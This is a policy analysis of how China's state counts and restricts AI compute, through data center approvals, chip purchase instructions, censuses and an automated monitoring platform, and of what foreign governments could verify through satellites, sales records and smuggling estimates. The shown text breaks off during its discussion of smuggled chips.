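# China's control over AI compute and whether other governments can verify it

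## Enforcing a limit at home and proving it abroad

Researchers and some governments have proposed limits on AI compute, the specialised chips and data centers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. If the United States and China agreed on such a limit, each would have to make its own companies, officials and agencies comply, and give the other grounds for believing that they do. Domestic enforcement depends on laws, licences, budgets and the willingness of provincial officials to obey the capital. A limit is verifiable if other governments can establish whether a state and its subjects are keeping it.

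The central government's great power over Chinese companies helps it enforce a limit at home, but doesn't make that limit easy for other governments to check. Beijing can give a data center operator an order without anyone having to send evidence to Washington. For instance, China has been building a national platform to monitor its own computing capacity, but foreign governments learn from it only what Beijing passes on, and then have to decide whether to believe it.

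Either ability can exist without the other, as the four combinations show for a limit on compute.

| | High verifiability | Low verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong enforcement** | Companies obey, and foreign governments can confirm it | Companies obey whatever the government orders, but foreign governments have little beyond its word |
| **Weak enforcement** | Companies break the limit, and foreign governments can see them do it | Companies break the limit at small, scattered sites that neither their own government nor foreign ones can find |

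Older cases fill most of the table. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia each firmly controlled their own nuclear forces, and each could inspect the other's bases up to eighteen times a year. The Soviet Union had similarly firm control of its biological laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had joined, did not provide for inspections. The Soviet leadership used this control to run a large secret weapons programme, and Western governments argued for years over what their fragments of evidence meant. Illegal clearing in the Brazilian Amazon belongs in the lower left cell because anyone with satellite images can measure it, but successive Brazilian governments have struggled to stop it.

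The Amazon example also shows that a limit can be verifiable without being reassuring, though the two are often confused. A limit is verifiable if outsiders can find out whether loggers, or chip owners, are obeying it, even when they are not.

### What a compute limit measures

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. An AI data center is a building or group of buildings where thousands of these chips work together over fast connections. It needs a lot of electricity and cooling. In a training run, which takes weeks or months, the chips process large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers can then use the same chips to run the finished model for customers.

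A training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, each of which is called a FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, and one PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, runs at about that speed at 16-bit precision. Analysts express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, so a Chinese chip with half the H100's speed counts as half of one. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which also affect how fast a training run goes. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as about one H100 because it has the same arithmetic speed, even though it has much more memory.

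Two calculations link these quantities. From the side of the model, training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. From the side of the hardware, the total is

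FLOP = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

Large training runs commonly achieve about 40 percent of the chips' top speed. At that rate, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2.9 million chip-days. That would take about a month on 100,000 H100s, or about nine and a half months on 10,000. The difference matters for verification because a state can hide 10,000 chips far more easily than 100,000. Training at 8-bit precision, as DeepSeek largely did, can nearly halve these times.

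Proposed limits on AI usually apply to compute because data and algorithms are hard to count, and anyone who has them can copy them with almost no effort. Chips are physical objects that a few companies design and even fewer can manufacture, and large numbers of them need buildings and power lines. But compute is only an approximate measure of what a model can do, which is what governments worry about. Each year, better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit gradually permits more capable models.

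### An example limit

Suppose the two governments agree to ban any training run above 10^26 FLOP unless the developer declares it and accepts monitoring. This rule adapts a reference case by the researcher Daley. The threshold is illustrative, but it has precedents in American law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A 2025 California law uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

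The threshold is now well below the largest training runs. Developers rarely publish their compute totals, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also found that the largest runs grew by a factor of four to five a year over the preceding decade. If that pace has held, the largest runs of late 2026 use a few times 10^27 FLOP. The example limit would then cover the leading laboratories' main runs and possibly many of their smaller ones, but not a model like DeepSeek-V3, which used about a thirtieth of the threshold.

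The rule allows large runs that developers declare, so a foreign government would have to confirm that the runs at declared facilities, the data centers a state has reported under the agreement, match their descriptions. It would also need some confidence that nobody is conducting a large run at an undeclared facility. This is much harder, because visiting declared facilities would not rule out such a run.

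If evidence of such a run did appear, its significance would depend on who was responsible. The breach would be a deliberate violation if the national leadership ordered or knowingly permitted it, and a failure of enforcement if companies, local officials or agencies committed it against the leadership's wishes. A warehouse in Inner Mongolia holding 30,000 undeclared chips would look much the same in satellite images in either case, but the sensible response would differ. Washington might ask Beijing to close a site that Beijing did not know about, whereas a site that Beijing had built in secret would put the whole agreement in doubt.

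Finding the warehouse requires monitoring, and the most important feature of any monitoring method is whether the observed state can refuse it. Unilateral monitoring, mainly through satellites, trade records and intelligence, needs no permission. Cooperative monitoring, such as inspections, shared records and devices inside data centers, works only if the observed state allows it. A powerful central government can order its companies to refuse inspectors as easily as it can order them to admit them.

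### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The leaders of the two governments discussed AI three times in 2026, but none of the public results includes a compute limit or a way to verify one.

At their first meeting of the year, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume dialogue on AI after a two-year gap. Officials had last held such a dialogue in May 2024, and an agreement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control followed later that year, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter analysis of the summit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the plan on 19 May but named no subject for the talks beyond the development and governance of AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet*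 (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI.

The few details came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes him on a "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That mostly requires domestic enforcement. Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have such models, so each has its own reasons to police its companies and less need to audit the other. A compute limit is harder because each side might gain by breaking it.

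Chinese specialists whose views the newsletter collected in May also favoured modest steps. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and channels for reporting incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incident reporting and model testing methods, but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively into" compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. Neither speaks for the government, but Cai's objection would apply to almost any inspection scheme drafted in Washington.

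Officials held the first round of the new dialogue in September, during the existing trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington days later, and the leaders made the arrangement more formal. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not for a more advanced class of system. The White House said both leaders had adopted the term, but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses only "artificial intelligence" when describing the same dialogue and channel.

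Of these arrangements, the incident channel comes closest to an exchange of evidence, but it is still some way from operating. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In a November speech, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet. A week later, nobody had published who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a working channel would carry only what the sender chose to send, so a government that had ordered a secret training run would be unlikely to report it there.

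The United States has also set limits on cooperation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump rejected global regulation of AI again in November (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Any agreement that sent foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers would presumably send some into American ones too, so Beijing alone does not account for the reluctance to accept cooperative monitoring.

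Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, 2026). His wording shifted between "any military decisions" and "major" military actions, which are very different commitments. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by Yang and Wang (2026), is vaguer still. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but the account does not mention military decisions. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

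*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding would fit the upper right cell of the table fairly well. Each leader can presumably impose such a rule on his own armed forces, but to confirm that he has, a foreign government would need to know how his army's command software behaves in a crisis, and armies do not show that to rivals.

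The existing restrictions on Chinese compute are American export controls, which China never agreed to. Bessent said in the same interview that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence. Earlier that week the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules further, including those for data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Licences give Washington some record of what it has allowed China to buy, but they don't cover the chips China makes for itself. Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200, as China tries to build up its own supply of chips.

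## How the Chinese state counts and restricts AI compute

Chinese law does not cap the AI compute that a company may hold or use. The government has powers over data centers and chips, but it created them for other purposes, mainly to save energy, prevent wasteful construction and reduce dependence on American suppliers. It would have to adapt these powers to enforce the example limit of 10^26 FLOP. Different powers apply when a company plans a data center, buys chips, runs them and sends computing jobs to other sites, and the penalties vary widely in severity.

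### Approving data centers

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, oversees project approval together with its provincial and city branches. Under 2016 State Council regulations, a company that builds a data center with its own money usually only has to file the project with local officials, who record it without deciding whether it should go ahead. However, rules that the NDRC issued in 2023 required an energy review for any project likely to use 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and a company that fails the review may not start building. About 400 H100s running all year, with their servers and cooling, would use that much. Local officials can therefore stop any site big enough to matter for a compute limit, but only on energy grounds, and the review does not restrict what the owner later trains there.

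Beijing has more obvious influence over where data centers go. In 2021 it made Qingyang, a city in the western province of Gansu, one of eight national computing hubs under the "East Data, West Computing" programme, although the city then had no large server halls. By the end of 2025 Qingyang had more than 110,000 PFLOPS of computing power, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), and the city planned 22 more data center buildings for 2026.

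There is less evidence that Beijing can hold construction back. Guo (2026) reported in the *Economic Information Daily* that the State Council, China's cabinet, called in September 2026 for a rational layout and orderly building. Local governments have their own reasons to build. For example, Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, subsidises computing and the electricity for it, and has invested over a billion yuan from a fund that prioritises power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu (2026).

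### Telling companies which chips to buy

The government controls chip purchases mostly through private instructions. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Government bodies and state-owned companies must also follow procurement rules on foreign AI chips. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) places these rules in the portfolio of Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing.

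Beijing can block imports by withholding approval. In December 2025 Nvidia hoped to deliver H200s before the Lunar New Year, but the Chinese side had not yet agreed, according to the trade publisher ChinaAET (2025). Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in five weeks.

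Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, announced in November that the shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing may have told companies to stop buying, the companies may have preferred Chinese chips, or the American conditions may have deterred them. Because Beijing gives such instructions privately, outsiders can't tell whether it ordered a halt, even when sales stop completely.

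Control over purchases is probably the most useful of these powers for limiting compute, since a company without chips cannot train anything. So far, Beijing has used it to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones, not to limit the total. To cap compute, the government would also have to restrict purchases of chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers, whose output it wants to raise. Purchase limits would also not affect the chips that companies have already installed, including smuggled ones.

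### From paper forms to automated monitoring

Until recently the state counted its compute mainly through forms that companies filled in. For 2024, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) required an entry for every computing center with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, according to *关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization to companies in the city. A center of that size has enough power for about 200 H100s, which would need forty years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is low enough for any plausible compute limit. The register's weakness is that companies write their own entries.

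In the spring of 2025, the NDRC and MIIT ran a broader census with the National Data Administration (NDA), an agency created under the NDRC in 2023. Shanghai's order for the census (2025) covered data centers that were built, under construction or planned. Companies had to report each site's capacity, its number of chips and the share of those chips made in China, as of midnight on 31 March. They had until 22 April, five days after the date of the order, to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB stick. The city said it would trace false returns and hold companies accountable for them. It also forbade companies to leak or sell the data. A foreign inspector would want the chip counts first, and under this order a company could not share them without official permission.

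In January 2026, MIIT's General Office ordered a move from forms to automatic data feeds. Its *Notice on Comprehensively Carrying Out Automated Monitoring of Computing Power* aims to put all the country's computing resources in a single ledger, according to the ministry-supervised newspaper China Electronics News (2026). Provinces and "key computing companies" were to join in two batches, through a system called the China Computing Power Platform. By the end of 2026, the system is meant to collect data automatically from all 31 provincial-level regions and the key companies. The notice also calls for a mechanism to check data quality, since automatically collected data can still be false. The published summaries do not explain who checks the data or what they check it against.

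The work appears to be ahead of schedule. Ten provincial platforms had connected by an industry conference in 2025, Fu (2026) reported for the news agency Cailian Press. At the same conference in September 2026, officials announced that all 31 had connected. Zhou (2026) reported for Xinhua that He Baohong, chief engineer of a research institute under MIIT, said the state could now determine how much computing power the country had and monitor its operation.

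This claim warrants caution. Two weeks later, China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) still described the system as "steadily connecting" the provincial platforms. A province can also connect its platform to the national one before all the data centers in the province send data to it. The September announcements did not give the share of capacity covered, the number of key companies connected, or any results from the data checks.

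### Busy chips and unknown models

Besides MIIT's monitoring system, the NDA has its own, which is still officially on trial. Its screens at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen show where computing resources are, how much work they are doing and what share of them is in use. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, told People's Daily that operators needed this information to schedule resources effectively.

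Data of this kind show how busy the chips are, but not what they are computing. A large training run would still produce a pattern in the data, because it keeps thousands of chips at one site working steadily for weeks, whereas customers' requests to a finished model rise and fall with the time of day. An analyst could use that pattern to choose which sites to examine more closely. To estimate the size of a run, the analyst would also need to know which chips worked on the same job and how many operations they performed. The usual measure of utilisation doesn't help much, since it records the share of time a chip is active, and an active chip may be running at a small fraction of its top speed.

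The government learns about models separately, through company filings. Interim measures issued in 2023 require companies that offer generative AI services to the public, in most cases, to pass a security assessment and file the service with the CAC. Companies had filed 748 services by the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The CAC can keep an unfiled service off the market, but a company files only after it has trained the model. The measures also exempt models that the developer does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could complete a training run far above 10^26 FLOP for its own use without filing anything.

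As a result, the state collects data on chips and public services, but not on the size of training runs. Beijing could probably get this data with one order, since large developers keep detailed logs of their runs. It would then be relying on the developers' own records, as it did with the census.

### Sending jobs to other data centers

For now, central dispatch is closer to a marketplace than to direct control over what China's chips do. A dispatcher takes a customer's job and data and sends them to a data center with suitable chips and spare capacity. At the end of 2025, the NDA's system monitored 1,129 facilities but could dispatch jobs to only 110,000 PFLOPS, or 7 percent of national capacity, according to figures in CCPIT. Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reported that more than twenty dispatch operators had joined the system by August 2026.

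MIIT is building a parallel scheme. Its action plan for connecting computing power (2025) covers "public" computing power, which seems to mean capacity that owners offer to outside users. The plan gives this capacity standard identifiers so that dispatchers can find it. In February 2026 the ministry called for regional and industry nodes under a national node, according to Li (2026).

In Shanghai, at least, suppliers join dispatch platforms by choice, so a company can keep a cluster to itself. A call for partners by two Shanghai agencies (2026) invited owners of computing power to apply to the city's platforms. Those accepted must report the type and scale of their resources, and may receive policy support or money in return. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether the network needed a unified scheduling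 authority. A dispatcher could refuse a suspicious job, but it has no power over a developer that trains on its own chips.

### Penalties

The clearest penalties come from laws that have little to do with AI. Under the Energy Conservation Law, officials can order a site that breaks mandatory efficiency standards to stop operating. Shanghai uses the law to inspect data centers above 800 standard racks, or about two megawatts, according to the city's 2025 notice on energy inspections. Under MIIT's inspection manual (2024), however, companies check themselves first. The CAC can suspend a generative AI service that breaks the 2023 measures. Shanghai threatened to hold companies accountable for false census returns but did not name a fine, and the published summaries of the January 2026 notice mention no penalties.

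Large companies could not safely ignore the notice. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan under laws on data and network security. The Communist Party also chooses the heads of the state-owned telecom companies, which run many of the country's data centers. If the leadership made a compute limit a priority, it would not need a special penalty to make the companies it knew about comply, but it would have more trouble with sites missing from its records.

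### The capacity outside the platform

Official figures give some idea of how much compute the state knows about but does not monitor automatically. At the end of March 2026, China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity, more than 80 percent of it in the eight hubs, according to CGTN (2026). The NDA's platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, or about 72 percent of the total. Guo gives a newer total for June, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) gives one for September, and Yicai has a newer figure for the platform.

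| Date | National AI capacity (million PFLOPS) | Connected to the NDA platform (million PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.59 | – |
| End of March 2026 | 1.88 | 1.37 |
| End of June 2026 | 2.19 | – |
| Late August 2026 | – | 1.45 |
| End of September 2026 | 2.59 | – |

The platform seems to cover a shrinking share of national capacity. It added 80,000 PFLOPS between March and late August, while the national total grew by about 300,000 between March and June. The platform's August figure is 66 percent of the national total for June and 56 percent of the total for September. Unless the NDA was using an old number, the capacity outside its platform has grown from 510,000 PFLOPS to between 700,000 and 1.1 million. MIIT's system may cover some of that capacity, but the ministry has not published a comparable figure.

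The Chinese state knows about this capacity. Officials can calculate the gap only because the national total includes the unconnected chips, presumably through company returns. An entirely undeclared site would be missing from both figures. Some of the unconnected capacity is at the hubs, not just at small, remote sites. The hubs held more than 80 percent of the national total in March, or at least 1.5 million PFLOPS, about 130,000 more than the platform monitored in the whole country.

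The March gap of 0.51 million PFLOPS equals about 510,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of their top speed, together they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days. This figure only illustrates scale, because nobody could pool the chips this way. Most are in different places and would have to communicate between them.

In the usual method of training, groups of chips process different parts of the data and exchange corrections to the model's parameters after each step. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 16 million tokens per step would reach 10^26 FLOP after about two million steps. At 16-bit precision, the corrections for each step total a terabyte, which would take 80 seconds to send between two cities over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Two million exchanges would take more than five years. The exchange is far quicker inside a single data center, where each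 chip has its own fast connection.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by exchanging corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. In the example, that would cut transfer time from years to days. But through the end of 2025, the largest public training runs over ordinary internet connections used less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP. Google has also trained a single model across several data centers, but it owned all of them and used its own chips, software and network.

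The unconnected Chinese sites have different owners, who presumably have customers to serve, and many use chips that do not work easily together. MIIT treats the technical problems as unfinished research. Its list of research tasks, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes a system for scheduling jobs across regions on mixed types of chips. The list also set a goal for 2026 of training stably for 30 days on 10,000 chips. Even if all were H100s, such a run would reach only about a tenth of the example limit.

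A single large site is a more realistic danger. If one owner had 30,000 of the 510,000 H100-equivalents in one place, it could complete the run in a little over three months.

### Military computing and divided authority

The civilian count probably leaves out most military computing. MIIT and the NDRC belong to the State Council, while the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission. Shanghai's census order went to telecom operators, data center owners and cloud companies. Asia Society describes a parallel military channel, in which the Commission's science and technology body has groups in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen that look for commercial advances the armed forces could use.

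The boundary between the civilian and military systems is also blurred. A university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist, according to procurement records described in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). Those chips might appear in a civilian register, a military one or neither. Xi Jinping leads both the party and the Central Military Commission, so he could order both companies and the military to keep to a limit. But MIIT has no obvious way to check the military's compliance and would have to rely on what the military reported, much as a foreign government would.

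Authority is divided on the civilian side too. In Asia Society's account, the CAC regulates algorithms and online services, MIIT handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the NDRC plans infrastructure. The science ministry funds research, and the police and intelligence ministries deal with security. None of them has both specialist expertise in assessing the risks of the most advanced models and authority across these fields. Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have some of the expertise but cannot give orders to companies. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but lacks the rank to direct the agencies that control chips and data centers. Asia Society finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in the United States.

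This matters less for a compute limit than for an agreement on dangerous capabilities, because officials can count operations without judging what a model can do. They would still have to combine data from three agencies, since MIIT and the NDA have separate monitoring systems and the CAC holds the filings on models. The 2025 census suggests that MIIT and the NDA can cooperate on a single count of chips. To check that a declared training run matched its description, officials would also need the developer's logs, which none of the three agencies now collects routinely.

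## What foreign governments can observe without China's permission

Without Chinese cooperation, foreign governments have to work from satellite images, company accounts, customs data, documents that Chinese buyers publish, and intelligence. None of these sources shows what a chip is computing, and foreign governments cannot look at Beijing's register of data centers, let alone a developer's logs.

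*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored data centers from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to those data centers, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. Watching what happens inside a data center requires access to it, but a foreign government can try to track new chips and search for hidden ones from a distance. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get stricter, because smaller sites can then break the limit and are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

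### Data centers in satellite images

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

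| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 79 years |

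Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW. They acknowledge that this figure is based on a single piece of open research, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to establish a lower limit on what satellites can detect, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more analysts.

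This threshold works well for the example limit of 10^26 FLOP, because an owner whose site was too small to spot reliably would need more than nine months to finish a forbidden run, or about five with 8-bit arithmetic. Stricter limits would be much harder to check. A 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach that in 29 days, and the shipping container in 290.

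The detection threshold also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 50,000 H100-equivalents could complete the example run in two months.

Satellites work much better on a site that its owner has not hidden. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the construction of a large Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia using seven high-resolution images and announcements from the company and local government. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch judged that the first building was running by June 2025, because it looked complete and the moving fans on its cooling towers had left coloured smears in the image. In March 2026, analysts saw water vapour over that building's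 towers, but a crane still stood over another building. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August, which brought the campus to an estimated 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei used all of them for one training run, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

However, the images do not show the chips, so Epoch relied on other reports for the chip models and for the share of racks in use in the area, about 76 percent. If all the racks were in use, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents, some 25,000 more. That difference is well above the satellite threshold for a whole site, and it depends on the 76 percent figure, which nobody can check from satellite images.

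Chinese chips may also make the satellite analyst's job slightly easier, because they use more power for the same computing capacity. The Horinger campus uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the rule of thumb for Nvidia's chips. A site filled with such chips would pass 10 MW at about 5,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about nineteen months to complete the example run. This advantage will shrink as Huawei's chips become more efficient.

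### Power records and intelligence

Electricity use might expose a data center that looks ordinary from above. A training cluster draws a large, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less power when people go home. But a steady 10 MW could also belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably missed many Chinese ones. Chinese utilities hold the meter readings, which is a more serious problem for a foreign government. An owner can also generate power on site, and then even the utility may have no readings.

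Intercepted communications probably reveal little about a training run, because the heavy traffic between chips stays on the data center's internal network. Downloads of training data and software cross the outside network, but they are modest and irregular. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment can help with underground sites. Someone has to place them nearby, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion about a particular building but not to search a whole country.

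Human sources are harder to assess. Any of the builders, suppliers, technicians and researchers at a secret site might talk, and a larger site needs more of them. Agencies have found well-protected sites before. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, after their intelligence services had watched the site for years. But an enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges, which have few other uses. A tip about a delivery of servers would be much weaker evidence, because an undeclared data center would contain the same equipment as the more than a thousand data centers that the Chinese state already monitors. Public sources do not show how well agencies could detect undeclared data centers by combining all their methods.

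### Sales records and Chinese-made chips

Outsiders know most about the chips that China bought legally from American companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates these purchases at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000, the narrowest for any source of Chinese compute in the article. Nvidia has to report its revenue to shareholders, and between late 2022 and 2025 it sold China models designed to comply with export rules, such as the H800 and H20. Analysts could therefore use the revenue from those models to estimate fairly well how many of the chips China had.

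When a Chinese company buys AI chips from Huawei rather than Nvidia, the sale produces no American export licence, foreign customs record or entry in Nvidia's accounts. Some smaller Chinese chip designers publish sales figures for investors, which ChinaTalk used to estimate their output. Huawei, the largest, does not say how many AI chips it ships. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere, but this doesn't show how many chips there are or which customers have them.

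The gap also weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that monitors could follow every AI chip from the factory because so few companies make the most advanced chips, memory and manufacturing equipment. Most of those companies are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. But China's own factories are under Beijing's jurisdiction, so monitors would need its permission to count what those factories produce.

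Without access to the factories, outsiders estimate Huawei's AI chip production from the supply of parts. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little of this memory. Epoch AI added up how much Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, old stockpiles and smuggling, then worked out how many AI chips each source could support. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million AI chips.

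| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The total equals about 880,000 H100-equivalents and matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations. When analysts took apart a 910C, they found a processor made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, both of which foreign suppliers can count. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile this year. After that, estimates will depend less on suppliers' counts and more on how much memory Chinese factories produce, which outsiders also have to infer.

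Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 have varied widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000, and Epoch now thinks Huawei made 800,000. Some of the difference may be chips that Huawei assembled from stockpiled foreign parts, which a forecast of Chinese manufacturing could easily leave out.

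Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of its range. Six percent would be around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch's figure for Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more pessimistic. It argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia, which implies that Huawei's starting output is below half a percent of Nvidia's 2027 output.

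These estimates agree closely enough for judging export controls, since all of them put Huawei far behind. Verification requires much more precision. A 10 percent error in Epoch's 2026 estimate would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, more than the Horinger campus holds.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese paperwork

Smuggling adds more uncertainty than Huawei does. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing outside China, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers inside China by the likely sales of each.

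The known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 90% of them from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Neither case shows how many of the chips reached China.

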